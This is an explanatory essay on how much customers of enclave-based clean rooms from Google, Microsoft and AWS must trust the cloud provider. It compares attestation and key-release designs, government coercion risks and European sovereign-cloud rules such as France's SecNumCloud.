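# The Cloud Provider as an Implicit Trusted Third Party in Enclave Clean Rooms

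## What an enclave clean room is and what the cloud provider supplies

A clean room is a service in which several parties compute on combined data without seeing each other's inputs. The usual customers are firms that would gain from pooling their records but cannot do so openly. For example, a money-laundering ring that spreads its accounts over several banks can look harmless to each of them, and a bank cannot simply hand its customer list to a competitor. Microsoft's *Unlock trusted data collaboration in financial services with Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*, a sales post from November 2026, also describes prime brokers adding up how much one client has borrowed from all of them, and trading venues comparing orders to catch market manipulation. Sometimes one firm brings a trained AI model, another brings sensitive inputs, and neither wants to reveal its contribution to the other.

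The older solution was a trusted third party, an outsider such as an accountant who sees all the data, does the calculation and reports only the answer. A dishonest accountant could leak the data or report a wrong answer. An enclave clean room replaces the accountant with a protected processor. In the main commercial products, the processor sits in a building owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the same company supplies software that the machine runs on. Often the company also checks the proof of what is running and hands over the decryption keys. How much the participants must trust that company, and the state that governs it, depends on which of these jobs it does.

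### Enclaves, attestation and key release

An enclave is an environment that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that only it can use, so the machine's operating software, which can normally read anything, should be able to read only ciphertext. In a cloud, the most important such software is the hypervisor, which divides one physical server into many rented virtual machines. Intel's SGX protects a single process, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, known as a confidential virtual machine. The word "enclave" covers both.

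The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A smaller one is better because any component could be faulty or malicious. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft write that a small enclave minimizes the trusted software but forces developers to restructure their programs, while a full virtual machine runs existing programs unchanged but often brings in a large body of software that depends on outside services.

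Attestation lets a remote customer check that the isolation is real, since anyone can run an ordinary computer and call it an enclave. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it, called a measurement, and signs a report containing that hash. Intel and AMD certify a signing key unique to each processor, so a customer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer then compares the measurement with the value the agreed program should produce.

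A matching measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is any good. In principle, a customer who trusts nobody could read all the source code, rebuild it and compare hashes. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the identical binary. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues consider such a review hopeless as a general method because reviewers miss critical flaws for years and cloud services often change weekly.

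The exchange has three roles, which Google Cloud takes from an Internet Engineering Task Force standard. The attester is the machine that reports on itself. The verifier checks the report and issues a verdict. The relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by granting access to a storage bucket. The verifier relies on the chip makers, who endorse the hardware, and on whoever supplies the list of known-good measurements. The verifier's owner decides what counts as a pass, and so has considerable power over people who see only the verdict.

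Each party's data arrives encrypted, and a key service holds the decryption key under a policy written by the data owner. If the enclave's attestation satisfies the policy, the service releases the key or decrypts on the enclave's behalf. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the attestation document also contains the enclave's public key. AWS uses it to encrypt the key service's response, so that someone who intercepts the response cannot read it.

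### Two banks and one program

Google's clean-room product, Confidential Space, is the easiest to follow because Google publishes full instructions. Its developer tutorial, *Secure shared data in use with Confidential Space*, describes two fictional banks, Primus Bank and Secundus Bank, that want to know which customers they share without exchanging their lists.

1. Each bank opens its own project on Google Cloud, creates a key in Google's key management service, encrypts its customer list and uploads the ciphertext. The banks give the commands. Google stores both the ciphertext and the keys.

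2. Primus writes the program and packages it as a container, a bundle holding the program and everything it needs to run. Primus publishes the container in a repository that it controls, and Secundus audits it.

3. Each bank writes a release policy stating which code may use its data, in what environment and under whose account. Primus can identify the program by name, since nobody else can change what the name points to. Secundus has no such assurance, so it identifies the program by its hash.

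4. Secundus starts a confidential virtual machine in its own project. Google supplies the physical server, the hypervisor, the firmware and a stripped-down operating system. A launcher inside that system fetches the container and records its measurement in a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of the security chip found in most laptops. Google runs that too.

5. The virtual machine sends its signed measurements to Google Cloud Attestation, Google's verifier. The verifier checks the signature, replays the log of what was loaded, and issues a signed token listing the facts it has confirmed.

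6. The program presents the token to Primus's and Secundus's access systems, both hosted by Google. Google's software compares the token with each bank's policy and, if everything matches, lets the program read and decrypt the two lists.

7. The program finds the customers who appear on both lists and writes their names to a storage bucket belonging to Secundus. The banks could just as well have agreed to send the result to both.

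The protection against the other bank looks solid. Secundus rents the machine and has full administrative rights over the project, but the operating system has no remote login, the disk is encrypted, and the program's secrets never reach the console. Primus can also withdraw access later. In the tutorial, when its contract with Secundus expires, Primus edits its policy to admit a new partner instead, and Secundus's next attempt to run the program fails.

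The audit in step 2 is a weaker point, as a Google tutorial unintentionally shows. Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment* includes a program that tells two people, Alex and Bola, who has the higher salary. The sample code tests whether Alex earns more than Bola, then whether Bola earns less than Alex, which is the same condition, and otherwise reports a tie. If Bola earns more, both are told that they earn the same. Attestation would pass this program every time, because it is the program they agreed to run.

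### The four functions

In the bank example, Google has custody of the machine, supplies the boot and host software, checks the attestation, and releases the keys.

Google has custody, meaning physical control, of the server. It owns the machine and decides who may enter the room. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes administrative access as limited, audited and transparent to customers, but neither bank can test from outside whether Google keeps that promise. The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design of a preview version of Confidential Space, but left out attacks by anyone with physical access to the processor.

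Boot and host software covers the hypervisor, the firmware, the virtual security chip and the operating system image. Google Cloud says it has blocked two attacks on this software. A customer who could start the machine with old firmware, or overwrite the firmware in memory and reboot, could replay any measurements and so defeat attestation. Google's control software stops the first attack and its hypervisor stops the second, but neither defence protects against whoever controls the hypervisor.

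Step 5 is checking the attestation. Google Cloud gathers the endorsements from the chip makers, keeps its own list of approved values and sets its own rules for a pass. On machines with AMD's SEV, an older relative of SEV-SNP and the type that both tutorials use, the evidence comes from Google's virtual security chip, so Google's software produces the report that Google's service then checks. On Intel TDX machines, the evidence comes from Intel's own module. Researchers have also found defects in the providers' attestation, which is a separate concern from concentration.

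Step 6, key release, can expose the data itself to the cloud provider's key service. In the salary example, Alex encrypts the figure by passing it to Google's key service, and the program later sends the ciphertext to the same service and gets the plain number back. A Google service outside the enclave therefore handles the unencrypted salary during both encryption and decryption. For larger datasets, Google Cloud describes a different arrangement, in which the owner encrypts the data with a separate key and the key service encrypts only that key. The service then never receives the data, but it can still decrypt the key needed to read it.

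The four functions can be split between parties, though some are easier to move than others. Google's *Use Confidential Space with protected resources*, another tutorial, covers data held outside Google Cloud. The data owner requests a type of token that it can check offline against a root certificate, then decides for itself whether to release anything. Google no longer controls key release, but it is still the verifier because it issues the token. For ordinary confidential virtual machines, customers can fetch the raw attestation report with open-source tools and have another party verify it. Custody is the hardest to move because the machine itself has to move, and in a rented cloud, control of the hypervisor goes with custody.

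### The products

Google performs all four functions in Confidential Space unless the customer takes extra steps to change that. The other large providers arrange these functions differently.

Azure Confidential Clean Rooms is Microsoft's equivalent. *Confidential Computing Roadmap* (DeMichillie, 2023), a guide since updated, dates its announcement to November 2024. By June 2026, Microsoft's documentation, *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*, described a limited preview that customers should not use in production or for personal data. Microsoft was still inviting customers to join a preview in late November 2026. The post from the same month urging banks to use it to find money launderers seems inconsistent with the restriction on personal data, since that work is hard to do without such data.

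Microsoft's design gives participants more to check than Google's does. Every party whose dataset a query uses must approve it. Microsoft publishes the source code of its containers, and customers can use GitHub, which Microsoft also owns, to confirm where a container came from. Microsoft says that data owners can keep their encryption keys and that participants can verify the enclave from the hardware's reports before releasing anything. Microsoft still has custody of the data and controls the host software.

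AWS Nitro Enclaves is a component for building a clean room. AWS publishes a sample application, and the customer has to write the rest. According to AWS's code documentation, reproduced on the site Rust Digger, the Nitro hypervisor supplies the measurements and AWS's own certificate system signs them. A customer checking a Nitro attestation therefore relies on AWS as the root of trust, whereas a customer on Intel TDX can trace the report to a chip maker. AWS lets customers write policies that release keys only to enclaves with particular measurements, and its key service checks the measurements and releases the key in one step. Customers may use an outside key service instead, but they have to build the checks themselves.

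| Product | Custody | Boot and host software | Attestation checking | Key release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Confidential Space | Google | Google | Google | Google by default; the data owner can take it over |
| Azure Confidential Clean Rooms (preview) | Microsoft | Microsoft, with container source published | Participants can verify the hardware reports | Data owners can retain their keys and must approve each query |
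| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | AWS | AWS signs the reports, and its key service checks them | AWS, or an outside service with its own checks |

The similarly named AWS Clean Rooms is a different kind of service, and a common one in advertising. When AWS answers customers' questions about the service's security, it describes rules on which queries a partner may run, minimum group sizes that stop anyone from singling out individuals, and differential privacy, which limits what results reveal about any one person. It does not mention enclaves. AWS reads the data while a query runs and deletes its temporary copy afterwards, so the parties are protected from each other but must rely on AWS's assurances about its own handling of the data.

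One exception is an optional tool, described in AWS's *Preparing encrypted data tables with Cryptographic Computing for Clean Rooms*, that limits what both AWS and the partners can learn. The partners agree on a secret key outside the service and, according to AWS, typically encrypt their tables on their own premises before uploading them. This may protect the encrypted columns from the provider better than an enclave would, because the provider never receives the key.

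Independent vendors mostly add a company to the arrangement without removing the large cloud provider. Duality, which sells tools for joint analysis of sensitive data, built its service on AWS Nitro Enclaves so that, in the words of AWS, "even Duality's operators couldn't access" the data during processing. Customers no longer have to trust Duality, but they still have to trust AWS. With Habu, a clean-room vendor on Azure, both partners keep their keys in Microsoft's key vault and give Habu access to them. Microsoft describes the program as running in an enclave that Habu provides on AMD SEV-SNP machines.

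A customer who dislikes one host has few others of the same size to choose from. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Together, these three American companies had 61 percent of the quarter's $168 billion. The largest non-American provider, China's Alibaba, had 4 percent. These shares are for cloud infrastructure in general, and the market for clean rooms may be more or less concentrated.

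### What makes the trust implicit

A threat model is a list of who might attack a system and how. The one for Confidential Space has three attackers: a malicious workload operator, a malicious client of the attestation service and a malicious data owner. The workload operator is the customer who rents the machine (Secundus in the example), not Google. Google Cloud describes the program's author, its operator and the data owners as mutually distrusting parties, and puts attacks on Google Cloud itself outside the document's scope. The list of parties therefore omits the host, which performs all four functions. The document discloses this in one line of a paragraph about scope, and a bank could approve the arrangement without ever deciding that it trusts Google with the result.

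Microsoft and AWS are more forthcoming. Microsoft lists the Azure operator among the parties its clean room helps protect data from. AWS calls protection from the cloud's operator the most important part of confidential computing and says that none of its operators has any mechanism for reaching customers' machines. For Nitro, though, this guarantee works best against AWS's staff. AWS also designs the system and signs the attestations, so a customer who doubts the company itself has little independent evidence to turn to.

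Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues would object that an enclave removes most of this trust. They treat the provider as untrusted except for the code it contributes inside the enclave, which the hardware measures like any other code. In their account, a hostile provider could slow the service down or withhold a security update, but it could not read the data. They also consider a provider coerced by a local authority into steering a user towards a doctored version of the program, and they propose a public, permanent register of all approved code so that auditors could detect this. If the hardware is secure, this is a good answer, and it shows that trust in the host could be much narrower than in Google's threat model.

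The condition about hardware is important, however. The same authors accept that enclaves do not defend against advanced physical attacks, and that a corrupted processor could sign a report with any contents. One remedy they suggest is to accept reports only from processors on an approved list of those in each cloud data centre. Somebody has to draw up that list, and the cloud provider is best placed to know which processors are in each data centre.

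## The case for relying on the cloud provider

People who are happy to leave these jobs to the cloud provider give two reasons. Some say the provider cannot read the data, so customers are not trusting it with anything that matters. Others concede that it might find a way to read the data, but argue that it has far more to lose than to gain by doing so. Sales material tends to combine the two arguments, but they need different evidence, because the first depends on processors and cryptography and the second on companies' incentives.

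### The claim that the provider is already excluded

The technical argument combines memory encryption, attestation and key release. With memory encryption, the host sees only ciphertext. The host cannot forge an attestation report, because a key certified by the chip maker must sign it. Key release prevents the host from obtaining a data owner's key for a program of its own. If all three work, Google learns little more than when Primus and Secundus ran their program and how much data went in and out, even if it owns the building and every server in it.

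Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, says without qualification that the cloud provider is "outside the trusted compute base" and that customers fully control their data. He makes the claim in the slides for a 2026 talk, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*. Microsoft was already telling customers in 2023 that enclaves protect them from cloud operators. One of its examples was the Royal Bank of Canada, which combines merchants' purchase records with its own card transactions in a clean room so that merchants can tailor offers to individual shoppers.

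Google's staff make similar claims. Gonzalez and Kolga (2025), in *Don't Trust, Verify*, list the cloud provider among those who cannot see inside Confidential Space. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, write that organisations can work on shared data without revealing it to one another or to Google Cloud. Both posts go further than the threat model in Google's own security overview, which leaves attacks on Google Cloud out of scope. The threat model is the safer guide because it specifies which attacks Google set out to stop.

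The chip makers designed their products around the same idea. In January 2023 Elena Reshetova, an Intel engineer, told the Linux kernel mailing list that an operating system inside an enclave no longer trusts the hypervisor beneath it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, called this "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was. Reshetova and an AMD engineer got the model accepted anyway, and the kernel documentation now treats a misbehaving host as a type of attacker.

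By default, Google's own verifier checks the company's claim that it is excluded. Since June 2026, Confidential Space customers have also been able to use Intel's verifier, Intel Trust Authority, before they release any keys, as Lugani and Narjala announced. NCC Group had tested attestation through both companies' verifiers in a review dated July 2025.

Microsoft's change was a public log called Signing Transparency, which had left preview by June 2026. It resembles the register of approved code that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues proposed. When a Microsoft team signs a new release of a covered service, it sends the signed record to the log. The log's software checks that the signer may release that service, adds a second signature, appends the record to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt that anyone can verify. A Merkle tree links hashes so that altering an old entry changes the hash at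 the top. According to Microsoft, an entry typically identifies the source code version, the build and the expected measurements, so an auditor can match a running service to a release that Microsoft registered beforehand.

Microsoft reasons that someone who steals a signing key can no longer use it quietly, because they must either skip the log, which makes the release look suspicious, or leave a permanent record of the malicious code. The security firm IOActive examined the service between April and June 2025 and, according to Microsoft, confirmed that it met its security commitments.

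The log covers only four Microsoft services, two of which are important to clean rooms: Azure's attestation verifier and the Managed HSM, which stores keys in dedicated security hardware. Customers can therefore check which releases Microsoft has registered for software that performs two of the four functions. The log does not cover the hypervisor or the clean-room product. An entry proves only that Microsoft released certain code, so someone still has to check whether the code is harmless.

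Microsoft also relies on the technology for its own secrets. After the Storm-0558 attack in 2023, it moved the service that signs tokens for Microsoft accounts onto Azure confidential virtual machines, as The Hacker News reported in *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). The move is good evidence that Microsoft thinks enclaves stop intruders and rogue employees, but it is not evidence that they protect customers from Microsoft, since Microsoft is both the host and the owner of the secret here.

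Apple is a better test, since it competes with Google in phones. In June 2026 it began extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, to machines in Google Cloud. However, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple does not rely solely on confidential computing against attackers with privileged access, and that it counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the service and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, the two companies also built an open-source host stack specifically for this arrangement. A bank that follows Google's tutorial gets much less protection. Apple's example suggests that a customer can come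 close to excluding the host if it is large enough to negotiate how the host is built.

It is doubtful that attestation supports the claim for everyone else. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines on the three big clouds, found that customers of every product still had to trust some of the provider's software. The chip makers also exclude attackers with physical access to the machine from their threat models. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that this implicitly assumes a trustworthy data centre. The other defence of present practice is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are good choices to run that data centre.

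### The claim that trust in the provider is well placed

Part of this case is that the provider has no stake in the outcome. Eisoldt and colleagues observe that when parties work together to combat money laundering, develop drugs or train machine-learning models, they worry mainly about each other's access and often regard the cloud provider as neutral. They suggest this as one possible reason why the products still require customers to trust the provider, though they did not survey customers. This seems plausible, since Secundus Bank could use Primus's customer list to poach customers, whereas Google has no retail bank that would compete for them.

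However, whether the cloud provider is neutral depends on the deal. Advertisers use Confidential Space to match their customer records for Google Ads, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, and in that case Google is both the host and the seller of the advertising. An AI developer who brings a valuable model to a clean room on Google Cloud is likewise entrusting it to a competitor.

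The physical security of the provider's data centres is another reason to rely on it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on the Ethereum research forum by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control ("TEE", or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave). To tap a server's memory, someone would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a live machine and get the results out, and several people would probably know. Guards are less useful against a single privileged insider who tampers with firmware from a keyboard.

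A cloud provider also risks losing business if it is caught stealing customers' data. Google's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure was about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that Google's managers thought a theft had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost them one quarter's cloud revenue. The expected loss would be about $27 million, and few banks' customer lists are worth that much to Google. This deterrent depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the business, so it would disappear if nobody could ever discover the theft.

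Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, makes this argument most candidly. The Ritual engineer quotes Glaze as saying that trying to remove the host from the trust boundary is a bad idea, because no security layer has ever been bulletproof. In Glaze's view, a provider has no business reason to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy it. Glaze sees the technology's role as making compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". Glaze's post *Move fast, make shit*, written at Google, makes the same argument at greater length.

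A provider that holds readable files can easily comply with a secret legal demand, which Glaze calls a blind subpoena, without the customer's knowledge. If the files are readable only inside an enclave, the provider has nothing useful to hand over and would have to attack its own product to comply, for instance by writing malicious firmware. This assumes that the provider doesn't also hold the keys. By default in Confidential Space, Google stores both the ciphertext and the keys, so a government could in principle direct its demand at the key service and bypass the enclave.

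Glaze also considers how to make a compelled attack visible. Google signs its firmware, so a special build for one victim would stand out. If a government insisted on sending the backdoor to everyone through the normal release process, a well-meaning provider could alert customers. It could make the service so slow that they noticed, or publish each binary a couple of weeks before using it so that researchers could compare it with the previous one. It could also publish the source code, since Glaze believes a non-authoritarian government may not force a company to publish false statements. Glaze accepts that a patient government might tolerate early publication of the binaries, because reverse engineering them is slow and costly.

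A bigger problem is that an attacker may have to pay for the attack only once. Glaze repeats a quip that an attacker needs to extract the secrets of just one processor, because the provider decides where each job runs and can send the victim's work to that machine. Glaze adds that Google found a way to steal a chip's secrets. A government that had paid to compromise one machine could use it against one customer after another, until someone noticed and the chip maker revoked the machine's keys.

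Customers' behaviour gives the argument some support. Azure once ran a private preview that let customers supply their own firmware, so that they could refuse to release secrets to any measurement they had not produced themselves. According to Glaze, too few wanted to maintain it. Glaze estimates that proper support would cost $20 million or more to build and at least $1 million a year to maintain. Those are small sums for Microsoft or Google, so weak demand was probably the main obstacle. But Glaze also writes in *Transparency has value* that customers do not take providers at their word and want to see the firmware's source code, so they seem to want to inspect the firmware without having to maintain it.

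AWS is the most open about asking for trust, since Amazon itself is the root of trust for Nitro Enclaves. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their comparison of systems meant to work without trust in the host, because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the host. The Ritual engineer does not count Nitro as an enclave technology, since it lacks the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's designs, but still considers its model the cleanest of the three clouds'. A Nitro customer checks one signed document that leads back to Amazon, while an Azure customer has to follow two certificate systems and replay a log of the machine's startup.

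The engineer thinks customers of all three clouds end up trusting the operator anyway. If so, Nitro's customers give up little in practice, and at least they know whom they are trusting. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that outsiders have also audited Nitro's design and published their findings. These audits are useful, but customers cannot use them to verify what Amazon is running today.

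### When the suspected thief is a government

Reputation is an effective deterrent between companies under the same legal system. If Google chose to steal Primus's customer list, Google itself would face the consequences. Primus could sue, regulators could demand documents, and an employee who exposed the theft would be reporting a crime.

Glaze argues that attacking customers is bad business for a provider, except when someone compels it at gunpoint. Glaze says this happened to colleagues in Russia. The risk is remote for most banks, but it may be the main worry for a foreign state. Suppose an American agency and a foreign ministry combine secret data in a clean room on Google's servers in the United States. Google is not equally independent of the two parties, because one of them belongs to the government whose laws Google must obey.

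The government would decide on the theft, but Google would bear most of the commercial damage, so the threat of lost sales does not deter the government. The secret may also be worth far more than any customer list. Even if the government cared about Google's revenue, a military secret worth billions of dollars to it would easily outweigh the expected loss of $27 million calculated earlier.

Discovery is also less likely, because an employee who reveals a secret state operation risks prosecution, and some colleagues may see the operation as legitimate or even patriotic. If the government can also forbid the provider to tell its customer (how far American law allows this is a separate question), the foreign ministry may never learn of the operation.

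Even if the story came out, many of Google's customers might stay. An American retailer has little reason to leave over its own government's spying on a foreign ministry. The American government is also a customer that providers want to keep. In March 2026 Microsoft made its confidential virtual machines available for every level of classified American government data, as it announced in *Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines*. A provider deciding whether to resist a demand from the American government would have to weigh that business against its foreign sales.

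The Ritual engineer reaches a similar conclusion: the argument from cost holds for one provider under one jurisdiction but does not fully apply in a different legal setting. Foreigners still have some protection. If the provider lacks the keys, a routine demand for records yields only ciphertext, and a government would need a special operation to get more. That is probably enough to protect a foreign hospital, but it is much less reassuring for a foreign weapons laboratory, because governments use special operations against that sort of target.

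### What each argument depends on

The claim that an enclave excludes the cloud provider is true only if the processor can protect the secrets it holds from whoever has physical possession of it. The firmware and host software that customers cannot inspect must also contain no route into the enclave. The provider must not secretly control the verifier or the key service, and the chip makers must never certify a fake machine, whether by mistake or under orders. Engineers can test much of this in a laboratory, and a single working attack could disprove the claim.

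Trusting the cloud provider can be reasonable even when a working attack on the enclave exists, as long as the provider has no wish to use the attack and keeps everyone else away from the machines. The argument for trust depends on whether the provider would gain from the particular secret, whether someone would discover a theft and be free to tell the victim, and whether enough customers would then leave, which they can do only if they have an alternative. It also depends on the provider's government having no easy, secret way to make the provider cooperate.

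## The case for a nationally controlled operator

A customer who worries that a government could quietly compel the cloud provider can look for a provider that answers to a different government. People who favor this approach accept that someone has to run the machines and could probably get at the data, but they want the operator to be a company within reach of their own courts and auditors. A cloud whose operator, location and governing law are supposed to be under the control of one state or bloc is called a sovereign cloud.

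ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, has worked out this position in the most detail. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) treats enclaves as a worthwhile extra defence but a poor substitute for a trustworthy operator.

### Four attackers

ANSSI tells customers to decide whom they are defending against before they choose a design. It describes four attackers.

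| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What enclaves add, according to ANSSI |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same machine | Pick up leaked information, or break out of its own virtual machine | An extra layer, since ordinary isolation should already be adequate |
| A malicious administrator | Alter a program before it starts, and try to read or change its memory while it runs | Their main purpose, on two demanding conditions |
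| Someone with physical access | Read and write memory chips, tap the connections between components, perhaps extract the processor's keys | Nothing that the hardware vendors promise |
| The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain | Copy the private keys on which attestation rests | Nothing that the hardware vendors promise |

ANSSI's example of a malicious administrator is a rogue employee, while its example of a physical attacker is a malicious cloud provider. An enclave might stop a Google technician who tries to steal data from a keyboard, but Google as a company can send people into the server room with equipment. The last row also covers anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier, which could include a government with authority over a chip maker.

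ANSSI thinks enclaves fall short in practice even against the administrator. To be protected, the customer must attest everything that runs inside the enclave, including whatever the provider puts there. In October 2025 ANSSI considered this impossible for confidential virtual machines on any commercial cloud. Customers often could not review the firmware that starts the machine, or the code of the virtual security chip that records what happens next. Some providers ran that chip outside the enclave, next to the hypervisor, where publishing its code would not have helped. The checks also tended to stop once the operating system had loaded, before the customer's own program began. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code.

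Enclaves that protect a single process do better here because some clouds let the customer control all the code. But many customers wrap their programs in another company's compatibility software to avoid rewriting them, and they then have to trust that software too.

The other condition is that the program must withstand a hostile host. Ordinary operating systems are designed to run on hardware that behaves correctly. A malicious hypervisor can send unexpected interrupts that change what the program does, or run it one instruction at a time and watch for patterns that reveal secrets. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly bypassed enclave protections in the ten years since they appeared. It adds that Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, has no profile for enclaves that customers use remotely.

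ANSSI adds that customers who bring their own key to the provider's key service still have to trust the provider, because the service uses that key. They could instead run a separate key service or hire another company to do so, but then a failure in the cloud service, the key service or the link between them stops the whole system.

All customers should turn on confidential virtual machines where they are available, since these make some attacks harder. But a customer that thinks its provider may be hostile should not rely on them. It should move to a provider it trusts or use dedicated machines in premises under physical control, and it can add enclaves there.

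Providers could fix part of this by opening their firmware to inspection and letting customers either customise or reproduce every component of the startup process, as ANSSI asks. However, publishing code does not protect against a provider that tampers with a machine in its own building, so this half of ANSSI's argument would still hold even with much better software.

### What section 19.6 demands

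ANSSI runs a qualification scheme for clouds called SecNumCloud. ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) contains the current rules, and its section 19.6 deals with protection from non-European law. In summary:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state.
- No single company based outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or votes, and all such companies together may not hold more than 39 percent. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
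- If the provider uses a supplier that is based outside the EU or under outside control, that supplier must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. The rule extends to technical data about customers, such as logs and certificates.
- Suppliers must leave the provider able to keep the service running, either with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. A supplier that itself holds the qualification is exempt.
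- The service must respect EU law on fundamental rights, and assessors may take the provider's links with a foreign government into account.
- The provider must tell customers within a month about any change that could affect compliance.

Other sections require the provider to store and process data in the EU, administer the service from there, and undergo a qualified security audit every year.

ANSSI says that enclaves alone cannot meet section 19.6. The section suggests two reasons. First, an American company that ran the servers would still have some technical means of reaching the data, because of the weaknesses that ANSSI lists. Second, most of the section is about ownership and continuity, which encryption cannot provide. An American company that owned and ran the server could not read data inside a flawless enclave, but it could still switch the server off.

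Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, made both points under oath in April 2026 to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. According to the minutes, *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he said that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data held by American companies, and protects even less against a "kill switch", a foreign order to cut off service. The cloud needs the key to process encrypted data, which gives the provider access to both. Strubel said enclaves were meant to solve this but were not yet reliable or widely usable enough to make trust in the provider unnecessary.

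Strubel concluded that SecNumCloud relies on the cloud operator to protect data from everyone else, but does not protect the data from the operator itself. This is why ANSSI insists that the operator be European.

### Disagreement among the neighbours

The Swiss government's National Cyber Security Centre assessed the same technology five months before ANSSI did, and much more favorably. Its *Confidential computing* (2025) says there is no technical security reason to avoid enclaves and recommends them for critical applications wherever they are feasible and affordable. It also says they contribute to digital sovereignty, because they let a country use foreign clouds while relying less on the provider's honesty.

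The two agencies differ over how a provider might cheat. NCSC considers a provider that conspires with the chip maker, and thinks this would be extremely hard to do, let alone keep secret. It regards timing attacks, which infer secrets from how long operations take, as the most relevant current threat, but describes many of them as theoretical. It does not separately consider a provider that attacks the hardware in its own data centre, which needs no conspiracy. NCSC also counts only the application and the enclave hardware as the trusted part of the system, although Eisoldt and colleagues found provider software inside that boundary in every product they examined. ANSSI's account seems closer to what customers can buy. NCSC's would be the better guide if providers opened their firmware and physical attacks proved impractical.

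Germany's data protection authorities leaned towards the French view. In a June 2025 resolution, DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing*, they objected to general advertising claims that the technology can keep data secret even from the cloud operator.

The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) shares ANSSI's aim but is more willing to work with American companies. The two agencies published a joint statement on cloud sovereignty in November 2025. In its summary, ANSSI (2025) names confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure as the risks of depending on technology from outside Europe, and says the agencies will develop common standards. The commitment is loose. heise online's *German-French Digital Summit* points out that the statement promises a joint approach only "where possible", and that previous heads of both agencies had announced a European label for secure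 clouds nine years earlier.

BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has proposed "sovereign control layers" over foreign technology. The examples in heise online's *"Blackmailability" concerns* are encryption, national data storage and control of update channels. In April 2026 BSI published C3A, a set of criteria for judging how much independence a cloud gives its users. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* (2026) describes the criteria as non-binding. In SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice* (2026), BSI's vice-president, Thomas Caspers, stresses that C3A covers emergencies in which the original supplier disappears at short notice.

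heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, replied that the criteria entrench dependence on the technology giants and do not protect against American law. Strubel similarly objects to scoring systems in general, arguing that a cloud is either exposed to foreign law or not, so a service can earn a good overall score while remaining fully exposed. That seems right for compelled access, though a score is still useful for measuring how hard it would be to leave a supplier.

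### How Europe's sovereign clouds are built

S3NS is the clearest example of a nationally controlled operator. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes it as a joint venture between Google and Thales, the French defence and technology group, while S3NS describes itself as a subsidiary of Thales in partnership with Google Cloud. The SecNumCloud rules cap Google's stake at 24 percent. ANSSI qualified the service for three years in December 2025, and its *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) certifies that the service offers protection from non-European law.

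S3NS's nearly 200 employees in France run the data centres and infrastructure, and Google supplies the software. Google Cloud describes the result as a standalone copy of its cloud, physically and logically isolated from the global one. Google Cloud is also previewing a German version.

Updates are the most delicate part, because whoever writes a cloud's software could hide a backdoor in it. Google sends each update to S3NS, whose systems divert it to a quarantine environment that holds no customer data. According to Thales, S3NS takes the compiled program apart with automated tools, checks it against security criteria and compares its behaviour with the previous version's before deciding whether to install the update for customers. Google therefore cannot install updates on the machines itself. S3NS can also read Google's source code.

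However, Thales says that S3NS updates five million system components in an average year, nearly 14,000 a day. If all 200 employees did nothing else, each would have to review about 70 a day, weekends included. The tools must therefore do nearly all of the reviewing, and they could miss a well-disguised flaw. Strubel conceded that reading code does not reveal every vulnerability, but said that S3NS examines Google's updates much more closely than Microsoft's updates are examined on French ministries' ordinary computers.

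Bleu applies the same idea to Microsoft's products, offering Azure and Microsoft 365. Orange Business describes it as a company with its own operating resources, owned equally by Orange and Capgemini, the French telecoms and consulting groups. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported in October that Bleu had opened for general use with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. Strubel had said in April that S3NS was still the only such hybrid with the SecNumCloud qualification.

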